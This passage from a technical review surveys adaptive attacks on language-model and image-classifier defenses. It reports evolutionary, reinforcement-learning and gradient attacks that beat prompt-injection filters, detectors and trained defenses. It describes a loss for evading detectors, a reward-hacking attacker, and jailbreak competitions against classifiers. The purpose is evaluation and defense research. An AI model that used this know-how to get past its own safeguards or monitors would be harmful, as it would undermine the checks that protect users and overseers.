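Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses email, files and other tools for a user. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful requests and GCG on 96%.

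Three other defenses train the model itself. Random spelling changes had already beaten circuit breakers about half the time, and reinforcement learning beat them on 100% of requests. StruQ trains a model to treat untrusted material as data and ignore any instructions in it. The reinforcement learning attacker got the model to output a chosen phrase in every case tested. When the attacker could also choose the phrase, it hacked its reward by repeating a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. The resulting high score is little evidence of how well the defense works.

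Meta-SecAlign is a more recent defense based on the same principle as StruQ. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, built its training data by inserting an unrelated instruction into the text that accompanied ordinary requests. They then trained the model to prefer answering the user's request over answering the inserted instruction. In 90% of the examples, the inserted instruction was at the start or end of the text, and in the rest it imitated a new turn in the conversation. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against this defense, while the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time.

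Nasr and colleagues compare these results with early adversarial training on images, which also used fixed or weak attacks and failed against new ones. Training on fresh attacks, as Mądry and colleagues did, worked better. But it may not be enough for text, since R2D2 was trained this way and a differently structured prompt still defeated it.

### Filters and hidden secrets

Four of the twelve defenses are filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. A filter is a separate classifier that checks text going into or out of the main model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. The evolutionary search had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, so it could look for injections that worked against both the filter and the agent.

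The last two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an unrelated one. If the agent still takes the same actions, the instructions for them probably came from the untrusted material.

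Reinforcement learning beat Data Sentinel in every case. The attacker had to avoid detection while making the model do a different task, such as detecting spam instead of judging whether a text was positive or negative. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. Nearly all the early attempts failed, but midway through training the attacker found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them.

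The search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker didn't know how the defense worked. Knowing the design raised the rate to 95%, because the search then found injections that behaved differently in MELON's two runs.

The table shows AgentDojo results for two underlying models. The second column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

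| Defense | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
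| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Several of these defenses did little even against the fixed attack. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The 1% figure for Spotlighting came from using it on top of Meta-SecAlign, which alone already lowered the rate to 5%. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks completed.

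The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defense. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense stopped a quarter of the search attacks, while Gemini stopped none. Nasr and colleagues think a larger attack budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

### How simple was the search?

The automated attack on eight of the twelve defenses was an evolutionary search. It was simple in that it used no gradients, but a capable language model generated the mutations using information about the goal and the earlier failures, so the search was much less crude than swapping random tokens.

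Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm made much difference. Their more elaborate version beat a plain one with a single pool of candidates in only a few settings. This suggests that the quality of the proposals mattered more than the rule for keeping them, as it did in Square Attack. But nobody ran the same search with a weaker model or with random word changes, so the retest can't show how much of the success was due to Gemini.

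The retest also provides little evidence about whether search beats gradients. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three kinds of attack. But in their one direct comparison, on RPO, the gradient attack GCG came within two percentage points of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, as in the attacks on KataGo, also uses gradients, though not the target's.

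Data Sentinel better illustrates how a gradient attack can miss a weakness. Its designers had tested it against GCG and found that it caught almost every attack. But the reinforcement learning attacker that beat it also had information about how the defense worked, so it may have succeeded more because it adapted to the defense than because it didn't use gradients.

Gradient attacks can work well when they are adapted to the defense. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight prompt injection defenses, mostly with versions of GCG, and the attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every one. The attacks targeted two small agents, based on Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with full access to both the agents and the defenses.

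To get past a detector, they gave GCG two goals at once:

L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to take the attacker's action, L_detect is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless, and α sets the balance between them. One detector flagged 61% of the original injections against the Vicuna agent and 1% of the new ones.

Two other defenses target the odd-looking strings that GCG produces. One blocks text with high perplexity, and the other paraphrases incoming text to break up the string. Zhan and colleagues attacked the perplexity filter with a gradient method that builds more natural text, and the paraphraser with strings designed to survive rewording. On the Llama agent, ordinary GCG strings succeeded 22% of the time against the filter and 8% against the paraphraser. The new attacks raised those rates to 61% and 54%.

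They also tried a genetic algorithm that had worked for jailbreaks, but it worked poorly for prompt injection. They suspect that an agent's long context requires a much longer adversarial string, and that mutation gets stuck without one. Nasr and colleagues had far more success with evolutionary search later that year. Their mutator may explain the difference, but the models, tasks and scoring also differed.

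### People and the search compared

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison pools the results of hundreds of people but includes only one run of the search per scenario. The search's results varied a lot from run to run, so several runs would probably have closed some of the gap.

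Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. One run of the search was therefore roughly as good as a skilled individual. People put more effort into some scenarios than others, which makes even this comparison uncertain.

The competition is a poor guide to which defenses work best. On one Spotlighting challenge, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the defense and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much easier to attack. These rates depend on who took part and how often they resubmitted successful attacks, since the competition rewarded shorter versions.

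### Replies from the defenders

In a later version of their Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues cite the retest and write that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks." In their own earlier test, GCG had succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version, though on a different benchmark from the one where the search reached 96%. Chawin Sitawarin, who helped design StruQ, ran the evolutionary attacks in the retest.

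Meta, which makes PromptGuard, doesn't mention the retest in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), but it also calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models and advises developers to limit what an agent can do. Under its rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and has access to the user's inbox should need approval before it sends anything.

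Other researchers have since improved the attacks and the attacker's training. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *PISmith* that standard reinforcement learning often stalls against strong defenses, because nearly every attempt fails and the attacker settles on a narrow range of prompts before it finds one that works. They changed the training so that the attacker keeps its prompts varied and learns more from its rare successes.

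In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) then used this attack on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. It succeeded on 97.9% of examples with no defense and 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign, where success means that at least one of ten tries worked. A simpler adaptive attack had succeeded on only 5.5% with Meta-SecAlign, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have thought the defense nearly solved the problem.

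Peng and colleagues, who include two of Meta-SecAlign's designers, also propose a new kind of training. The model answers a prompt that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then receives the same prompt without the injection and computes how likely each word of that answer is. Training discourages the words that the copy rates as unlikely. This lowered the attack's success rate to 9.0%, even though the attacker trained specifically against the new model. The result is promising, but the defense's designers tested it themselves and used a single strong attack.

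*SecPO* (2026) describes a way to include search in training, much as Mądry and colleagues did with PGD. At each step, one language model proposes several injections for every training example, another judges how well they worked, and the defended model trains on the most successful one. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics chips.

### Learning from failed attempts

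In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by learning from earlier attempts. They built 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another, for example by trying to extract a password or get a bad paper accepted. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier responses, while the defender starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests.

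| Defender | Attack success, first round only | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The abstract that Jain and colleagues published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.)

More rounds would raise the success rate even for an attacker who learned nothing. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra tries, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller test on three scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the responses to them, and in none of 36 when it could not, although it still had 15 tries. In these scenarios, learning from failure mattered far more than extra tries. The random spelling attack, by contrast, often succeeded without learning, but it had up to 10,000 tries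 per request.

In another small test, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender started fresh each round, and in 17 of 54 when it kept the conversation history. An attacker can often remove this advantage by opening a new session.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials but on a different model in only 11.8%. This helps explain why fixed lists of attacks are weak tests. An attack found on one system often fails on another that is just as vulnerable to a fresh search.

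*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On a small Qwen model, the success rate across the tested defenses averaged 21.7% for the most successful fixed attack and 41.8% for the most successful adaptive one. This comparison may overstate the gap, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. Their defense trains a model to reason about whether each action serves the user's request. It kept the average success rate of six adaptive attacks below 4% on two small models.

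Ordinary program code that checks a chatbot's responses survived a long adaptive attack without any retraining. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a chatbot. It eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself, but the code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits secrets that a developer can list in advance. It would be harder to write one for harmful advice, or for an email that the user might have wanted to send.

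## Defenses that limit the search itself

Most of the defenses so far try to make a model fail less often. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also make the failures harder to find. Simple search needs many tries and, unless it is only repeated sampling, feedback on which tries came closest. The company receives every query and decides what to send back, so it can restrict both.

### Spotting near-identical queries

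An attacker running a search like Square Attack sends a classifier hundreds or thousands of versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector around this difference. "Stateful" means that the defense remembers earlier queries instead of judging each one alone. It works like this:

1. A small neural network, trained to give similar pictures similar codes, turns each incoming image into 256 numbers.
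2. The detector compares the new code with those of the same user's earlier images and averages the distances to the 50 nearest.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the company closes the account.

The classifier still makes the same mistakes, so Chen and colleagues measured how many accounts an attacker would need to find one. On CIFAR-10, with only labels visible, the Boundary Attack set off the detector an average of 288 times per adversarial example, and a version of NES did so 6,377 times. They then designed attacks whose queries looked less alike. The best of these still needed about 97 accounts. Avoiding detection altogether would have raised the price of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500, based on what Google then charged for image queries.

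How often the detector wrongly flags ordinary users depends on its threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger the detector if someone sent them all in random order. At that rate, a customer who sends thousands of harmless pictures could easily lose their account, and the researchers concede that a real service may need fewer false alarms.

The detector can't catch a transfer attack, because the attacker does the searching on another model. To defend against these attacks, Chen and colleagues suggested adding a form of adversarial training, which raised the classifier's error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The detector also doesn't help if the attacker is satisfied with any misclassified image. The original classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker would find one after trying about 13 random images.

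In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers can always open more accounts, so their defense rejects suspicious queries no matter who sends them. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, slides a short window along them, and turns the contents of each window into a code with a secret one-way function. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint and rejects the image if more than 25 of them match those of an earlier image.

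Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four datasets, with up to 100,000 queries per image, and no attack succeeded. Blacklight usually detected an attack within two to seven queries, though the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. Against the earlier detector, attackers who continued after each ban succeeded 78% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. That detector clears its history after every alarm, so it flagged less than 2% of their queries.

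Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images, and after a false alarm the user has one picture rejected but keeps the account. The company has to clear its stored fingerprints from time to time, but if it did so daily, an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest of the five attacks on CIFAR-10.

Blacklight relies on attackers needing many queries. When Li and colleagues simulated a hypothetical attacker who could run PGD with perfect gradients, the attack took only about three queries, and Blacklight's detection rate fell to 81%.

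Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that later adaptive attacks weakened both defenses and two similar ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a newer detector and reports that the same kind of adaptive attack succeeds against it only by making large changes to the image.

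### Hiding or blurring the scores

A company can also return less information, such as labels without scores. In Li and colleagues' tests without a defense, NES needed a median of 1,961 queries on CIFAR-10 with scores and 6,447 with only labels. On ImageNet the median was 10,213 with scores, while fewer than half of the label-only attacks finished within 100,000 queries. But HopSkipJump, an attack designed to use only labels, needed a median of only 957 on CIFAR-10, although under a different distance limit. Hiding the scores also hurts customers who use them to judge how far to trust a label.

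The defense in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) still returns scores but makes them unreliable by adding a little random noise to every incoming image before classifying it. The label rarely changes, but the scores shift slightly each time, so the attacker can't be sure whether a change to the image helped.

In the earlier example with two numbers, the first random change lowered the margin from 0.20 to 0.15. Suppose each reported margin includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker comparing two noisy readings would wrongly discard the change about 24% of the time. Sending each image 16 times and averaging the readings would cut this to about 0.2%, but would take 16 times as many queries.

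The table shows the share of attacks that had not succeeded after 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.05 for every attack except SimBA, which had an ℓ2 limit. Qin and colleagues let the attackers tune their step sizes and average up to ten repeats, and used more noise on the adversarially trained network, which tolerates it better.

| | No defense | Noise | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and noise |
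|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 96.6% | 93.6% | 89.5% | 87.4% |
| NES failed | 1% | 5% | 81% | 84% |
| Bandits failed | 3% | 48% | 62% | 89% |
| SimBA failed | 4% | 55% | 64% | 91% |
| SignHunter failed | 3% | 23% | 48% | 74% |
| Square Attack failed | 2% | 12% | 50% | 73% |

Noise alone did little against Square Attack and lowered accuracy for ordinary users by three points. Qin and colleagues' analysis suggests that the defense's effect depends on how large the noise is compared with the attacker's steps. Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels at once, so a good step often stands out despite the noise. Noise was much more useful in combination with adversarial training, which leaves fewer adversarial examples to find and probably makes each step's effect smaller.

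### Restricting access to language models

Companies can withhold the word probabilities that suffix searches rely on, as Anthropic did with Claude, but legitimate developers then lose them too. Withholding them doesn't affect repeated sampling, which needs only the answers. It also may not stop evolutionary search, because the attacker can have another language model score the answers, as Nasr and colleagues did.

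Rate limits have to be high enough for business customers. In 2019 Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute per user, according to Chen and colleagues, so a search of 10,000 queries would have taken under six minutes. Account bans work better when accounts are expensive or require proof of identity. Detecting near-identical queries is probably harder for text than for images, since many businesses send the same prompt thousands of times with only a name or a paragraph changed.

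Companies can also use separate classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs, as several of the twelve retested defenses did. Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of this approach.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules describing permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote prompts and answers of both kinds. Sharma and colleagues then translated and reworded them, added known and machine-generated jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results and a large set of harmless text. The answer classifier updates its estimate of harm after every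 token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

The main test was a competition to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in an area. Sharma and colleagues focused on these because building a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner can't tell which answers are wrong. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. (Real steps are unlikely to be independent, since a method that works on one question often works on others.)

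The company invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports described a method that worked on all ten questions, though nine described one that worked on more than six.

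This prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But the human testers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so their results are not evidence about the later version.

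In a public demonstration of such a system in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions, according to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The demonstration gave participants better feedback than a real attacker would have. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, but someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, while in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set them off and retrain the classifiers when it found a weakness.

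*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with its prompt. To save computation, it first screens every conversation with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations. The model has to compute these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends the most suspicious traffic, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

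Cunningham and colleagues tested this system and three earlier designs by paying attackers to try to get answers to eight questions. The researchers called an attack a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the old system | Queries by attackers | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
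|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. The savings in computation are large and clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the old system's rate, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time.

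Results from paid competitions can also understate what other attackers might achieve. Nobody in the competition found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the competition found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that the time its experts needed to jailbreak models on biological misuse requests differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, gives the increase as 10 minutes to 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Still, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

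The improvement was uneven. Davies reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours of work for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, as general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to companies' work on safeguards.

Hours of expert work are a useful measure only while attacks require experts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A company facing such a technique has to consider computing costs and how many queries it lets users make, as well as people's time.

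*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of tests by Timm and colleagues, reports that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000. But AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 came out, some of them within hours. The security company Penligent reports this from GPT-5.6's system card, OpenAI's description of its tests of the model. OpenAI blocked the specific jailbreaks before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

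These results don't necessarily conflict. FAR.AI tested the released model without adaptive attacks, while AISI tested versions from before the final fixes. A price floor of $14,000 applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

### Fewer failures, or failures that cost more to find

If an attacker spends c on each independent try and each try succeeds with probability p, the attacker spends c/p on average per success. Adversarial training and better refusal training aim to lower p by reducing the number of inputs that cause a failure. Account bans raise c without changing p. Classifiers lower p for the whole system, even if the model behind them is as easy to jailbreak as before.

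Measuring only how much effort an attack takes can't separate these effects. If a jailbreak used to take ten minutes and now takes seven hours, the model may have fewer weaknesses, or it may have just as many that are harder to find. The difference matters to users who run into failures by accident, because slowing down a search doesn't protect them. It also matters when an attacker can search on one model and transfer the result to another, because limiting queries to the target then has little effect.

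Making the search slower and more expensive can still be worthwhile. Many would-be attackers will give up after a few hours or can't afford thousands of dollars. A long search also leaves a trail of failed attempts, which gives the company time to notice the attacker and fix the weakness.

This benefit shrinks if attackers share what they find. One person may spend 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then give it to thousands of others, who can use it with almost no effort. The protection then depends on both how long the jailbreak took to find and how quickly the company discovers and blocks it.

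None of these limits applies to an open-weight model. An attacker can download it, run it with no query limit and no account to ban, and read every probability and gradient. The attacker can also leave out any separate classifier the developer supplied. Chen and colleagues point out that their detector, which protects image classifiers, is useless once an attacker has the weights, because the defender can't see the search. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

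For these models, a defense can help only by reducing failures. The limits on closed models also become less useful as open models catch up, because an attacker can switch to an open model that is good enough for the task. AISI's 2025 report estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in capability. In July 2026, an assessment by AISI and its American counterpart found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks.

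## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases so far. A gradient counts as usable if an attacker with full access could follow it to a failure without repairing the gradient first.

| Target | Feedback | Tries | Knowledge supplied by people | Usable gradient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image defenses with hidden gradients | Scores | 16,384 model runs per step | Little | Only after repair | SPSA and repaired gradients about equal |
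| Undefended image classifiers | Scores | 31 to 197 on average | Shape, size and color of the changes | Yes | Random squares beat attacks that estimate gradients |
| Adversarially trained image classifiers | Scores | Thousands, or up to a million on digits | The same | Yes | Gradients usually won, except on handwritten digits |
| KataGo | Game results and the outputs of KataGo's network | 2,223 GPU-days of training | Practice against weaker versions first | Not tried | Trained opponents won; crude ones failed once KataGo used search |
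| Game scores and program tests | Score | 798 games per round on Atari | The scoring rule | Usually none | Search found loopholes |
| Reward models | Score | Up to 60,000 answers | None | Yes, for training | Best-of-n selection and gradient-based training much alike |
| Chat models, by suffix search | Probability of the reply's first word | Up to 10,000 per run | Handwritten template | Yes, but a weak guide | Some near ties; gradients won at equal compute |
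| Chat models, by repeated variation | Answers only | Up to 10,000 | Kinds of variation | Not tried | Broke most requests to leading 2024 models; no universal jailbreak on two of four 2026 models |
| Twelve language-model defenses | Ratings by another model | Up to 800 per scenario for the evolutionary search | Goals, and sometimes the defense's design | Rarely tried | Adaptive attacks beat most; gradients about equal in one comparison |
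| Services that limit queries | Blocked, noisy or missing | Up to 100,000 | Ways to avoid detection | Hidden from the attacker | Defenders won at first; later attacks weakened some detectors |

No single column explains the results. Six explanations for the success of simple search are plausible, and several can be true at once.

### Hidden gradients

If simple search wins because defenses hide their gradients, it should beat gradient attacks where gradients are misleading and lose to them elsewhere. Gradient attacks should also do as well as search once someone repairs the gradient. Results on the early image defenses fit this explanation well. SPSA, a gradient-free search method, lowered PixelDefend's accuracy by 65 points, and so did an attack that used a repaired gradient. Against adversarial training, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD, a gradient attack.

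Croce and Hein (2020) report a much broader test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They introduced AutoAttack, which combines three gradient attacks with Square Attack, and ran it with fixed settings on dozens of published defenses.

One of the gradient attacks tries to increase the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. The gradient of this loss shrinks to nothing as p approaches 1. A defender can cause that by accident, because multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant pushes p towards 1 without changing a single label. Croce and Hein therefore gave another attack a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

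−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores. Any constant multiplying the scores cancels out.

The choice of loss can decide which attack seems stronger. One CIFAR-10 defense kept 89.48% accuracy under the gradient attack with the usual loss, 35.82% under Square Attack, which uses random search, and 0% under a gradient attack that used the new loss and aimed at particular wrong labels. Across the 46 models in the main comparison, Square Attack beat the gradient attack with the usual loss on 16 but beat the best of the three gradient attacks on only 9.

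Hidden gradients explain many of simple search's unexpected wins, and a badly chosen loss explains some of the others. But these causes only explain why gradient attacks fail, not why random changes work, or why they work so well on ordinary classifiers whose gradients are fine.

### Failures that are close but rare

Plain random noise usually doesn't fool an image classifier, and *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) explains why. Noise should be enough if models fail so often that finding a failure takes little skill, so this result is evidence against that possibility.

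If the boundary between two labels is flat, the worst-case change to an image goes straight towards it. A random direction in d dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of its length points towards or away from it. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to reach the boundary, or about 388 times as long for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels.

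Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who draws m random directions and then finds the best combination of them. The factor drops to √(d/m), so an attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only 10 times as long as the worst-case one. In tests on 1,000 images per network, the factor was 10.4 for two ImageNet networks and 11.0 for a small CIFAR-10 network.

The proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat, and this requirement is strictest for pure noise. The main measurements stopped at 1% of the dimensions, so the factor of 388 is an extrapolation. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except at corners where three labels meet.

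Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran the argument in the other direction. They started from a model's errors on noisy images and asked how close the nearest adversarial example should be:

1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. The noise has a typical length of σ√d.
2. Measure μ, the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong.
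3. Assume that the boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ.
4. The distance to the boundary is then −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error should be at a distance of 0.23. The noise typically has a length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance. In one ImageNet example, noise with a length of about 31 produced a particular wrong label once in a thousand tries. The formula predicted that label at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found it at 0.189.

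The argument assumes that the boundary is flat and that noise never changes the correct label, which is reasonable at these noise levels. Most models Ford and colleagues tested came close to the prediction. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models had their nearest known errors somewhat further away than predicted. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was a clear exception, because adversarial training had made it more robust to small changes but not to noise.

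The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not require a flat boundary. Whatever shape the errors form, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. However, the theorem does not bound the distance from the original, clean image to an error.

Together these results show that failures can be very close to an image and still be extremely rare among random changes. Suppose an attacker is allowed to make changes ten times as long as the shortest one that fools the classifier. If the decision boundary is flat and the image has 150,528 dimensions, fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ random changes of that length would fool the classifier, so repeated random sampling is hopeless.

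Random search does better because it keeps its progress. It might accept 1,000 steps of equal length, each moving the image slightly closer to the boundary. The parts of these steps that point toward the boundary add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the sideways parts point in random directions and add up only in proportion to the square root of that number. If the 1,000 steps together just reach the boundary, the total change is about 15 times as long as the worst-case change, instead of hundreds of times as long. About half of all random steps would move the image closer, so the search would take roughly 2,000 queries.

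Undefended classifiers often leave that much room. On ImageNet, the Euclidean version of Square Attack could change an image by a distance of up to 5, which is 26 times the distance in Ford and colleagues' example, though the comparison is rough because the networks were different. Adversarial training moves the boundary further away, which leaves the search less room. This is consistent with Square Attack's success rate dropping to 16% on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, though that test also had a tighter limit.

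The same calculation explains why testing on noisy images is a useful check on a defense. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses that hid their gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and found no improvement on noisy images. The defenses made errors harder for gradient attacks to find but didn't move them any further from the original images.

Repeated sampling without feedback did work on text. The geometry doesn't apply there, because jailbreaks have no perturbation limit ε and random spelling changes leave the harmful request readable. Failures were much rarer in the simulated humanoid and in KataGo with search. Simple search has therefore succeeded whether or not the target's failures were common.

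### Knowledge built into the random changes

On convex problems, an attacker who can't read the gradient may need about n times as many queries as one who can, where n is the number of dimensions. Nesterov proved in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011) that his random methods usually do no worse than that. The published version, by Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), has the same bound.

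The factor comes from the estimate that these methods use. Like SPSA, they multiply a random direction by the slope measured along it. The average of many such estimates is accurate, but a single estimate g is usually much too long:

E‖g‖² ≤ (n + 4)·‖∇f‖²

Nearly all the extra length points sideways, so the method has to take steps about n times smaller to keep the sideways error from outweighing the progress.

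Real attacks need far fewer queries than it takes to estimate a full gradient by changing each input number separately. One such estimate for Inception-v3 takes 268,204 queries, but the Bandits attack needed an average of 1,117 to produce an adversarial example. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), which introduced Bandits, gives three reasons for the difference.

A rough gradient is good enough for an attack. In one experiment, a one-step attack used the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of an image's pixel values and random signs for the rest. About 60% of the signs were then correct, since half of the random ones were right by chance. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images at ε = 0.05.

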